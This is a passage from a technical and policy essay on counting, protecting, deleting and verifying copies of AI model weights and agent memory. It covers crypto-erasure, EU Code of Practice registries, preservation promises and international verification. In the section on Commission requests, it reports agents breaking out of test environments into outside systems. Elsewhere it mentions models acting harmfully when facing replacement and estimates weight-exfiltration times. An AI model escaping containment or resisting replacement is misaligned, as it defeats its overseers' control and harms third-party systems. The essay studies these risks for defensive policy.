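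This method has a weakness that an inspector could use to show that a company once stored particular weights. Someone who obtains the file's keys and can guess the exact contents of a block can repeat the encryption and compare the result with what is left on the disk. A match proves that the block was there, though it doesn't recover any data. An inspector who already has the original weights would need only the keys. Peterson and Burns treat this as a flaw, and their second method avoids it by encrypting each block under a random key and using that key, encrypted under the file's key, as the stub. This adds 48 bytes per block instead of 16.

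Either way, the system must actually overwrite the stubs. On a flash drive, one leftover 4 KB page of old stubs could be enough to recover 1 MB of data, and a backup that includes the stubs could be enough to recover the whole file. For copies outside the building, Peterson and Burns suggest splitting each random key into two shares, both needed to read the data. A patient might keep one share of the key to a medical record on a smartcard, and could then delete every copy of the record by destroying the card, or accidentally by losing it. The company that split its key among five directors, any three of whom can reconstruct it, is less likely to lose data by accident but would have to destroy three shares to delete anything.

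### Three owners of one file

Peterson and Burns expect their methods to work in systems that find shared blocks by content. This requires the system to compare blocks before encrypting them. If the owners encrypt their files before saving them, deduplication and key destruction interfere with each other.

In the 2 TB example, if the training team, the serving team and the archive each encrypt the file under their own random key, the three ciphertexts share no data, and the pool stores 6 TB. Convergent encryption lets the pool store a single copy again by deriving the key from the file itself, as *K* = *H*(*F*), where *H* is a hash function. The same file then always gives the same key and the same ciphertext, so the pool stores 2 TB. Each team keeps *K* encrypted under its own private key.

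| | Separate random keys | Key derived from the content |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the main pool | 6 TB | 2 TB |
| Effect when the archive destroys its key | Its ciphertext becomes unreadable | None on the weights, which the other two teams can still open |
| What it takes to delete the weights | Destroying three different keys | Destroying every copy of *K*, under all three private keys and anywhere else |
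| Can an inspector who has the original find the file in the pool? | No | Yes, by encrypting the original and comparing |

If *H* is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, the key is the file's fingerprint, which may also appear on a public model page, in an inventory of the company's models or in an auditor's search list. Any of these would then contain a copy of the decryption key. A system can prevent this by mixing a secret into the hash, but then the company has to account for the copies of that secret.

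A company that owns all three copies can encrypt the file once under one random key and have all three teams save the same ciphertext. This takes 2 TB, and the company only has to destroy one key to delete the file. Three unrelated customers of a cloud provider wouldn't want a stranger's deletion to end their own access, so they have to give up either the shared storage or the ability to delete the data independently. The company faces a similar choice with a fine-tuned model B that shares blocks with A. If it uses separate keys, it can delete A without affecting B, but it has to store all of B, including the blocks B shares with A.

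### Counting keys instead of files

Now suppose the company backs up the file containing *K* like its other files, with 30 daily snapshots, a mirror and four weekly tape backups. After a month, the 32-byte key has 66 names and six physical copies. Deleting the key from its folder removes two names and no physical copies, and the last snapshot that contains it expires on day 30. The weights' snapshots expire on the same day, so destroying the key saves no time, although it does make the weights on any lost tapes unreadable.

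The patent on Boneh and Lipton's system, *Method for revoking computer backup files using cryptographic techniques*, describes backing up the key file after encrypting it under a master key. The company then has to account for the copies of the master key. Adding more layers of encryption only shifts the problem to another key, because there must always be a last key that no other key protects.

That key has to survive accidents and still be easy to destroy completely. Perlman (2007), in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, considers this combination difficult and proposes having an outside service, an "ephemerizer", manage short-lived keys. Customers need to trust the service only minimally, but it has to make sure it has no forgotten backups of the keys, and they have to trust that it has done so.

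Many companies use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys, uses them internally, and can be set never to release them in readable form. If a company keeps the root key in two such modules in different buildings, an auditor has to account for two numbered devices instead of snapshots and tapes. Modules often let administrators copy keys to another module or export them in encrypted form, so the auditor also has to check those settings and the record of exports since the key was created. The module can't stop an authorised user from using it to unlock the weights and then saving a readable copy.

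The device also has to erase what it claims to erase. Reardon and colleagues cite tests in which some flash drives reported a successful erasure but left the whole file system available. They also describe a more cautious design, in which the drive encrypts everything under a key that exists only in its controller. To clear the drive, the controller erases that key, then erases every block, writes a known pattern and erases the blocks again. This is much slower than destroying only the key, but the data is still gone if either the key erasure or the block erasure fails.

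An honest company can keep track of keys more easily than weights, because it can restrict the keys to two places from the start. A dishonest one can hide a key far more easily than a model, because copying 32 bytes may leave no trace in the logs, whereas copying 2 TB leaves a large entry. It would also need a ciphertext to decrypt, but it would probably still have several after a supposed deletion, since the method is designed so that nobody has to collect them. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) avoids this problem by using quantum states, which nobody can copy, but anyone can copy the bits that make up ordinary keys and ciphertexts.

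### Copies that a model writes itself

An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks for a user, may keep notes about that user for months. The model writes most of these notes. In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), Alice tells her agent that her new door code is 74200. The agent records this as a fact, mentions it in a summary of the day, and a week later uses the summary to update her profile. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message, deleting the message leaves the code in all three notes. The code may also remain in the search index, in unused parts of the database and in last night's backup.

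A separate key for each note doesn't help, because the system would destroy only the key to Alice's message. Ameur and colleagues built a system, Linera, in which the key to each note depends on the keys to everything it came from:

*k*<sub>note</sub> = HKDF(*k*<sub>1</sub> ‖ … ‖ *k<sub>m</sub>* ‖ *r*)

Here *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k<sub>m</sub>* are the keys to the note's sources, *r* is a value specific to the note, ‖ joins strings, and HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. If one source key is gone, nobody can compute the key to the note, or to any later note based on it. The system doesn't have to find these notes, which may be in backups that it can't reach.

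The keys to the original messages come from a tree in which each value determines the two below it, so a single secret at the top is enough to compute them all. To forget one message, the system replaces that secret with a few values from lower in the tree, from which it can compute every key except the one for that message. This adds at most 32 values of 40 bytes each.

The system must also identify which sources a note came from. Under the strict rule, a note's sources are everything in the model's context when it wrote the note. A looser rule includes only the three items most similar to the note.

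To test this, Ameur and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write notes on ten long conversations in which they planted 71 secrets, such as door codes. They asked each system to forget the messages containing the secrets, then gave a simulated attacker every file and all current keys. They counted a secret as leaked even if the attacker could find only its topic.

| Method | Secrets leaked, out of 71 |
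|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Separate keys for each item or period | 67 |
| Linera, looser rule | 13 |
| Linera, strict rule | 0 |

The strict rule erases many notes because it deletes any note that had even one forgotten message among its sources. If a user deletes 1% of all messages at random, a note based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about 0.99<sup>*f*</sup>, which is 37% for 100 messages. In the test, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. When the model worked from only four messages at a time, it lost 3.8% of the notes, and the notes were also better for answering questions. The system can have the model rewrite lost notes from the remaining messages, which took 19 minutes for the whole-session notes.

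Ameur and colleagues also tested mem0, a widely available memory program. They gave it six messages, from which it wrote 11 notes, and had it delete the three notes related to the secrets. None of the remaining notes mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because it saves the text of deleted notes in a history table. With Linera, the attacker found nothing, but only one of the 11 notes remained.

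The guarantee doesn't cover the model's weights, the computer's memory at the moment of forgetting, or copies someone made before the request. If Alice mentioned her code in a second message, forgetting the first message doesn't delete the code. Everything the model reads must also pass through the system, which can't otherwise trace a note to its source.

Ameur and colleagues overstate their result when they write that an operator can show that no key to the forgotten data exists anywhere. Their proof assumes that the attacker never sees the secret state from before the request. That state is a small file, and if the operator backed it up the night before, anyone with the backup can compute the old keys and read the door code in all three notes.

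A developer could use the same design for a family of models by making the key to each quantised or fine-tuned version depend on the key to its parent. Destroying the parent's key would then make every stored descendant unreadable, including versions the developer had forgotten. The developer would first have to re-encrypt any descendant it wanted to keep, and the method would not affect any version that an engineer had saved outside the system.

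## Who holds frontier model weights, and how their copies are tracked

A developer can destroy only the keys, snapshots and tapes it controls, and it often doesn't control every machine that holds its weights. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) may rent a training cluster from one cloud company and sell access to the finished model through two or three others. It may also install the model on the premises of a customer whose data can't leave the building.

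### Where the copies are

| Place | What is there | Who runs the disks |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The current weights in memory and recent checkpoints on disk | The developer or a cloud company |
| Checkpoint store | Earlier states of the training run | The developer or a cloud company |
| Developer's own service | One set of weights in memory for each group of processors, and often another on a local disk | The developer or a cloud company |
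| Partner's cloud | The same, in each region where the partner runs the model | The partner |
| Customer's site | At least one full set of weights | The customer |
| Archive | Retired models | The developer or a storage firm |

A cloud provider that sells access to a model doesn't always have a copy of the weights, because it can pass requests on to the developer's machines. Customers get the same answers either way, so a list of the providers that offer a model doesn't show where its weights are.

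If the partners run the model themselves, the number of copies grows quickly. Suppose three cloud companies each serve the 2 TB model in five regions. The developer uploads one file per region, and the cloud company keeps three replicas of it. In each region, ten groups of processors load the weights from a local disk into memory.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Files the developer uploaded | 15 |
| Physical copies in cloud storage | 45 |
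| Physical copies on local disks | 150 |
| Physical copies in memory | 150 |
| All physical copies | 345 |

If the providers replace the three replicas with 14 fragments (ten plus four extra), the total falls to 315, but the developer still sees 15 files. A provider normally promises not to lose a file and decides for itself how many replicas to keep. A developer that wants to know the number has to ask for it in the contract, then either trust the provider's answer or send an auditor.

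### The registry in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains. Independent experts have drafted a Code of Practice with more detailed commitments, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights. Meta and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

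Signatories promise in Commitment 6 of that chapter to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial website that reproduces the full text. Appendix 4.2 sets six objectives for protecting "unreleased model parameters" and gives a method for each.

| Objective | Method |
|---|---|
| Accountability for all stored copies | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations where the weights are stored |
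| No unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls on every device that stores weights, and an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage |
| No unauthorised access in transit or at rest | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer |
| No unauthorised access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off |
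| No unauthorised access during use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", on hardware that can attest to the software it runs |
| No unauthorised physical access | Entry to data centres only for staff who need it, and regular inspections for people and devices that shouldn't be there |

"Unreleased" here appears to mean that the public can't download the weights. A model that millions of people use through a chatbot would still count as unreleased, because the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Once a developer publishes its weights, it can no longer account for all the copies. If it deletes them, it needs a complete registry to know that it has deleted every copy.

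To keep decrypted weights in memory only, a developer has to switch off or encrypt crash dumps and the disk space that the operating system uses as extra memory on every serving machine.

The rule about keys makes it harder to delete a model by destroying its key. A Trusted Platform Module normally belongs to a single computer. If 50 groups of processors each load the weights from their own encrypted disk, at least 50 computers need access to a key. A developer that relies on key destruction therefore has to track those computers and any server that distributes keys to them.

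Appendix 4.2 covers only model parameters, so it doesn't call for a registry of training datasets. A signatory could follow it fully and still be unable to tell a court how many copies of a disputed dataset it has.

### What the registry must record about snapshots and replicas

Appendix 4.2 mentions devices and locations, but not snapshots, replicas or backups. Its objective is accountability for all copies, yet a list of devices doesn't give the number of copies. The company in the earlier 2 TB example has the weights in a main pool, a mirror, four weekly tape backups and the local disks of its 50 serving groups. Depending on what it counts, it gets one of these figures:

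| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Storage systems, tape sets and local disks | 56 |
| Physical copies, leaving out memory | 64 |
| Names | 248 |
| Drives in the main pool that hold at least one fragment | about 9,400 |

The last figure assumes a pool of 10,000 drives that spreads the file as widely as large systems normally do. A literal reading of "all devices" would require the company to list each of those drives. In practice, the company would probably register the pool as a single device and keep a separate inventory of the drives.

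A snapshot doesn't add a device, so the registry stays correct when the pool takes one. Problems begin when someone deletes the file. If an engineer removes the weights from the live folders and crosses the pool off the registry, the entry is gone but the snapshots still contain the whole model for up to 30 days. To support an upper-limit claim, each entry would need more than the name of a device:

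- the hashes of the weights files, and a link to any quantised or fine-tuned versions
- the date on which the last snapshot containing the file expires
- the replicas, and whether the system can create more without anyone's approval
- the serial numbers of backup tapes or drives, and the end date of any retention lock
- every device that holds the decryption key
- how and when the company sanitised the storage, recorded before it closes the entry.

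A developer can record the account and region of a file in a rented cloud, but may have to list the number of replicas as "unknown". That is more useful than an unsupported "1" because an auditor then knows where to ask.

The company also has to keep the registry up to date. Facebook's developers mostly forgot to write deletion code when the software didn't require it, and engineers who have to fill in a registry by hand will probably forget entries too. The server that releases decryption keys could create the entries instead. A machine can't open the weights without the key, so each new machine that requests it would be added to the registry. The server still wouldn't detect someone on an approved machine saving a decrypted copy elsewhere.

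Many older models may drop out of the registry without being deleted. Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for preventing dangerous theft, since a thief could simply download the better model. But as public models improve, they will overtake more closed ones, and a developer may stop tracking an old model that still exists on dozens of disks and tapes. A court could still order the developer to destroy that model because of its training data, even if better models are available for free.

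Developers have good reasons to resist more detailed rules. Storage systems differ, and a rule that fixed the number of replicas or banned snapshots might prevent a company from recovering from a disk failure. A detailed registry would also help a thief find which of the 56 places has the weakest protection. The Code partly avoids these problems by stating objectives and by adding "as appropriate" to the requirements on encryption and confidential computing, but that flexibility makes it harder for a regulator to show that a company has broken its promise. A better compromise might be to regulate what the registry records and leave the storage design to the company, which could take as many snapshots as it likes as long as it knows when the last one expires.

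Appendix 4.2 describes the registry as internal. Under Appendix 4.5, signatories bring in independent reviewers if they lack the expertise to check that their security works. A company that trusts its own experts might therefore never show the registry to an outsider unless the regulator asks for it.

### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on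 26 August.

One set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Such a summary describes what a developer trained its model on, but not where the dataset is now or how many copies exist.

The Commission sent the other set, on security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models and buildings, particularly how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital. It also asked what access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor a model's use after release. Neither Nemko Digital nor Mondaq mentions a question about the registry or the number of copies. A signatory might well describe its registry when explaining how it prevents theft,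 but the Commission has not published the answers.

The legal force of the requests is not entirely clear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a provider may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it answers incorrectly. Requests to model developers fall under a separate provision, and Mondaq describes them as binding. The European Commission's *Article 91* summarises this provision, which requires the Commission to state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and a deadline. According to Mondaq, the Commission must also warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that listed its serving sites but left out a backup warehouse would therefore risk a fine. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for inadequate security at €15 million or 3%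 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The companies answered, and the Commission was still analysing their replies in early November. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their security practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

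Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that in July an OpenAI agent used an unknown flaw in a proxy server to get from its test environment onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems. It also reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its past test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

These accounts describe break-ins, not models copying their own weights, but they matter for tracking weights because Appendix 4.4 of the Code relies on isolated test environments to prevent such copying. Anthropic also found its three cases only by searching old records, and a company could discover just as late that a person or an agent had copied its weights. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents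 are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

It is also unclear how early in a model's development the law applies. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and experts cited by Hardwareluxx doubt that it covers these incidents. But a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Checkpoints from an unfinished training run may therefore fall outside the Act until such an escape, although signatories have promised to protect their models throughout development.

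An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament criticises the system for relying on developers' declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about computing power and test results. The number of stored copies would be harder to verify than either, because a copy can be kept on a shelf without being used.

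### Keeping the weights in fewer places

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the US research institute RAND recommended that developers centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls. The report defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. RAND's later guidance, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends that developers encrypt weights, restrict access by role, and store them on secure servers rather than local devices, but it doesn't suggest a maximum number of copies.

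The argument for fewer places is partly arithmetic. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of success at each place in a year, independently of the others. With *n* places, the chance that they succeed at least once is

*P* = 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

For two places that is about 2%, and for the 56 places in the example it is about 43%. A company with only two places can also guard each one better. But a single site that holds everything is a more attractive target, and one corrupt administrator there could have access to every model the company owns.

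Centralising reduces the number of places that hold the weights but not necessarily the number of copies, since a single building can contain hundreds of serving groups, each with a full set of weights. An inspector may care more about the number of places, because it is easier to watch the exits of one building than those of 15 cloud regions. But developers serve models from many regions because they need more electricity and processors than one site can supply, and because some customers want their data to stay in their own country.

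### Reasons to keep more copies

Developers also need spare copies to avoid losing a model. A model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and retraining it wouldn't produce exactly the same weights.

Suppose any single copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. A company that keeps only one copy for 30 years has a 26% chance of losing the model. If it keeps copies at two sites and can replace a lost one within a month, it loses the model only if the other copy also fails in that month. The chance of that is

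2 × 0.01 × (0.01 / 12) ≈ 0.000017

per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over 30 years. This assumes that the two copies fail independently. A software fault or a malicious administrator could destroy both at once, so a careful company might keep a third copy offline. Even so, preserving a model takes only two or three copies, far fewer than serving it to the public.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* extends the promise to future models that the company uses heavily internally. Anthropic made the promise partly because some users are attached to older models and researchers can still learn from them. Another reason was that, in tests, some of its models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. More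 speculatively, Anthropic also thinks that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic described preservation as a small and cheap first step. Offering a model to the public costs much more, and that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. A developer that retires a model can therefore remove it from most of its serving machines while keeping it in an archive. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and it was the company's first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitments as going beyond anything at other AI companies.

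Anthropic has signed the EU Code and promised not to delete the archived weights, so it will have to protect them until it publishes them or a better public model makes them exempt. The promise doesn't specify how many copies Anthropic will keep or what will happen to them if the company closes. A liquidator might treat the weights as an asset to sell. The promise also has no explicit exception for court orders, although a valid order to destroy a model would presumably take priority over a voluntary promise.

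A promise to preserve a model is much easier to check than a promise to delete it. Anthropic can show that at least one copy of Claude Opus 3 exists by running it, but it can't show in the same way that there are no more than, say, three copies, because information about known copies can't rule out another one elsewhere.

### How rival states could check each other

A state that cheats on an agreement to limit a dangerous model would have far more resources than a dishonest company. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check a future agreement on AI. They assume that governments take part in developing AI and that a state might put great effort into cheating.

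For some agreements, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, because a state could run one more copy that the inspectors don't know about. Their most promising solution is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and to monitor that data centre closely.

#### Tracking chips instead of files

Most of the proposals track AI chips, which are much easier to count than files. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. They could then count the chips there and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Future chips might report their location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers around the world. Physical inspections could start immediately, while location reporting probably requires chips that are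 harder to tamper with.

A count of chips also gives a rough upper limit on running copies. The number of secret copies the state can run at full speed is at most the number of chips inspectors can't account for, divided by the number needed to hold one copy of the model in memory. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, so 1,000 missing chips could run 40 copies. If the state quantises the model to about 4.5 bits per number, as in Kimi K3's files, a copy needs only seven chips and the limit rises to 142. The state could also run the model slowly on ordinary computers, which inspectors wouldn't be tracking.

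Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method, called compute accounting, for detecting secret training runs. A data centre's operator records what its chips do, lets the other side verify the records, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Over 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can verify how 700,000 of them were used, at most 20,000 could have gone to anything else.

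Tracking chips can make a hidden copy of model weights harder to use, but it can't limit how many copies are stored or show that no hidden copy exists. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, while a stored copy takes up a tenth of a 20 TB hard disk. A country has many millions of ordinary disks, and no inspector will account for them all.

#### Confining the weights

To keep weights inside a data centre, the operator has to control both network connections and physical access. One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals for preventing secret training could help control the network connections. They suggest connecting perhaps 128 chips to each other with fast links but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to carry the model's answers, but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run.

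A slow link would also delay a thief sending out the weights, and Appendix 4.3 of the EU Code suggests output limits for the same purpose. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each, or 4 MB per second. A thief who took over the entire connection could send the 2 TB file in less than six days, but users would notice that the service had stopped. If the thief could use only 1% of the connection without being noticed, the transfer would take about 19 months.

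| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 40 KB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 579 days |
| 4-bit version | 560 GB | 162 days |
| An adapter for a model the thief already has | 52 MB | 22 minutes |

Limits on output therefore help protect large models but do little for a small adapter. They also don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a portable drive. To prevent this, inspectors would need to search people at the exits, or the operator would need to prevent anyone from copying decrypted weights onto a portable device.

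The timing of the agreement also matters. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation. The equivalent for weights is to have inspectors in place before training begins, so that every copy starts inside a building they are watching. If the model already exists when the two states sign, the inspectors would have to trust each side's account of what happened to the weights before they arrived, because even perfect monitoring from then on can't reveal a drive that had already left the building.

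States may also not want foreign inspectors near their most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but it also gives inspectors more chances to steal secrets. They add that an international agreement might not be necessary for a while if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security for its weights, because its government could then control frontier AI through domestic rules.

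#### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work with a model may know about a copy that inspectors would not find. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents and can cover many kinds of claim. An inspector could interview storage administrators separately and compare their answers about old backups, test clusters and missing drives.

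Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report. On 24 November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to Anadolu Agency's *EU launches 'whistleblower tool' for AI to ensure safety, transparency* (2025), people can use it in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Whistleblowers in a rival state would need a channel that their own government couldn't monitor, and probably protection for their families.

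The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently. The chance of at least one report is then 64% if 20 people know and 14% if only three do. A secret training run involves many engineers, technicians and suppliers, but a single administrator can copy 2 TB in under half an hour without telling anyone.

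## What can be proved to an outside party

Cryptographers have designed protocols that let an inspector check a claim mathematically, without relying on witnesses. A verifier sends questions over a network, and a prover can answer them correctly only if its claim is true. Most of these protocols support claims that data exists, but a regulator or a rival state usually wants to know that data doesn't exist, which is much harder to prove.

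| Claim | Method | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy exists | Questions about random blocks of the file | The prover can't predict the questions |
| At least *n* copies exist | The same questions about *n* differently encoded copies | The prover can't re-encode a copy before the deadline |
| No copy is on this device | Filling the device with random data | The verifier knows its full capacity, and nobody helps it from outside |
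| At most *n* machines can open the file | Hardware that signs statements about its software | Nobody has tampered with the hardware or has a readable copy elsewhere |
| At most *n* copies exist anywhere | None that uses messages alone | |

### At least one copy

Suppose a developer has archived a retired 2 TB model with a storage firm and wants to check that the firm still has it, without downloading it. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2013) starts with a simple method. Before the upload, the developer hashes the file with a secret key and keeps the result. Later it sends the firm the key and asks for the hash, which the firm can compute only if it has the file. But each check uses up one key, and the firm has to read the whole file every time, which takes more than two hours at 250 MB per second.

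Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, found a way to check a file by sampling it:

1. The developer cuts the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each one.
2. It uploads the blocks and tags, and keeps only the keys.
3. For each check, it sends the firm a random selection of block numbers.
4. The firm combines the selected blocks and their tags into one short proof.
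5. The developer uses its keys to check the proof, without needing the blocks.

This works because anyone can combine the tags of two blocks into a valid tag for their sum. The question and the answer are each only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, whatever the size of the file.

If a fraction *p* of the blocks is missing and the developer asks about *c* random blocks, the chance of noticing is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*c*</sup>

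If 1% of the blocks are missing, a check of 460 random blocks has a 1 − 0.99<sup>460</sup> chance, or about 99%, of including at least one of them. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use this example in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* for a file with 10,000 blocks, but the formula doesn't depend on the file's length, so 460 blocks are also enough for the 2 TB model. However, 1% of that model is 20 GB. If the firm has lost only one 4 KB block out of 488 million, a check of 460 blocks has roughly a one in a million chance of including it.

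Proofs of retrievability also deal with small losses. In Juels and Kaliski's version, the developer adds redundancy to the file, encrypts it, and mixes in random check blocks that look just like the encrypted data. Later it asks for some of the check blocks by position. If the firm has thrown away 20% of the file, each check block has a one-in-five chance of being gone, and asking for 100 of them will almost certainly reveal the loss. The check will probably miss three damaged bits, but the redundancy is enough to repair them. A firm that passes therefore almost certainly has enough data to rebuild the whole model. The method enlarges the file by perhaps 15%, to 2.3 TB, and the check blocks eventually run out, because the firm learns the position of each one the developer asks for.

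*Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) also uses random sampling. It points out that the earlier protocols store verification data with the owner or in public keys, not on a shared ledger.

Such proofs would suit a promise like Anthropic's to preserve the weights of its retired models, because an outsider could check the archive regularly without anyone having to run the models. The proofs don't show where the file is, since the firm could fetch the selected blocks from another company. A firm could also pretend to have no copy by giving wrong answers.

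### At least *n* copies

A customer who pays for three identical replicas can't verify them by asking the firm the same questions three times, because the firm can keep one copy and answer every question from it. The firm may do this without intending to cheat, since a deduplicating pool automatically reduces three identical files to one set of blocks. Deduplication then removes the protection against disk failures that the extra replicas were meant to provide.

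The customer can prevent it by encrypting each replica under a different key before uploading it, so the three share no blocks. Without the keys, the firm can't produce one encrypted replica from another. The customer then checks each replica separately.

This fails if the prover has the keys, as a developer would when proving something about its own weights. It could keep one readable copy and encrypt the selected blocks whenever the verifier asks for them. Proofs of replication prevent this by making the encoding slow. Suppose encoding a replica takes ten hours, because each step needs the result of the previous one, and the verifier wants an answer within a minute. The developer then has to keep the encoded replicas in storage. But if it has secretly built a chip that encodes 600 times faster than the verifier expects, it can keep just one copy and still answer in time.

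Three encoded replicas may all be on one disk, so a single fire could destroy them all. The proof also sets no upper limit on the number of copies, because the developer may have kept the original file and any number of further replicas.

### What a skipped upload reveals

Deduplication can also let someone who has no agreement with the storage provider learn that a file is stored there. To save bandwidth, some cloud services have the customer's software send a file's hash before the file itself. If the pool already contains that file, the server adds a pointer and the software skips the upload. Harnik and others pointed out in 2010 that the customer can notice the skipped upload. Uploading 2 TB takes nearly half an hour even over a fast connection, while a skipped upload ends almost immediately. An inspector who has the original weights could therefore find out whether anyone has saved the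 same file in that pool.

A match doesn't show who saved the file, how many names it has, or how many replicas the provider keeps. The blocks may even belong to a snapshot of a file that its owner deleted weeks ago, which would be valuable to know when checking a deletion. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence. The owner may have encrypted, quantised or re-sharded the weights, or put them in another pool, and many providers may look for duplicates only within each customer's account.

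The inspector also has to cancel the upload before it finishes. Otherwise the pool will contain the inspector's own copy, and every later test will detect that copy.

An attacker can use the same method to guess small secrets. If a standard letter contains a four-digit code, the attacker can try to upload all 10,000 versions and see which one the software skips. A provider can stop this by always receiving the whole file and removing duplicates afterwards on its own machines, but it then saves no bandwidth.

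### Why answers alone can't set an upper limit

Take any protocol that consists only of messages, and suppose that an honest company with *n* copies of a model passes it. A dishonest company also has *n* copies in its data centre, plus one on a drive that it has unplugged and locked in a safe. It answers every question exactly as the honest company would. The verifier receives the same messages from both, so

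Pr(accept | *n* copies) = Pr(accept | *n* copies and one in the safe)

The honest and dishonest companies give identical answers, so any test that rejected the dishonest company would also reject the honest one. This also holds when *n* is zero. Asking more questions or using faster computers doesn't help the verifier.

The argument is very general, but it depends on premises that don't always hold, such as the premise that a company can compute every answer from a single copy. Proofs of replication are an exception, since their deadlines force the prover to have several encoded copies ready. But this only makes it harder to pass with too few copies, because a company with an extra copy can still do everything that a company without it can do.

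More importantly, the extra copy must not change any of the company's answers. If the company needed all its storage space to answer, it could not leave the drive in the safe with the weights on it. The company must also be free to choose its answers, and it may not be if they come from hardware it can't control.

Finally, the company must have been able to make the extra copy. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and a company might have had no chance to copy ordinary weights if they had never left a closely monitored site, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal.

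*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that a state might be unable to convince others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. Ordinary training spreads many copies across separate chips. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not prove deletion, because someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. The paper calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that, once such a model exists, other states should at least monitor what the developer runs and watch for weights being moved elsewhere.

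### Filling a device with random data

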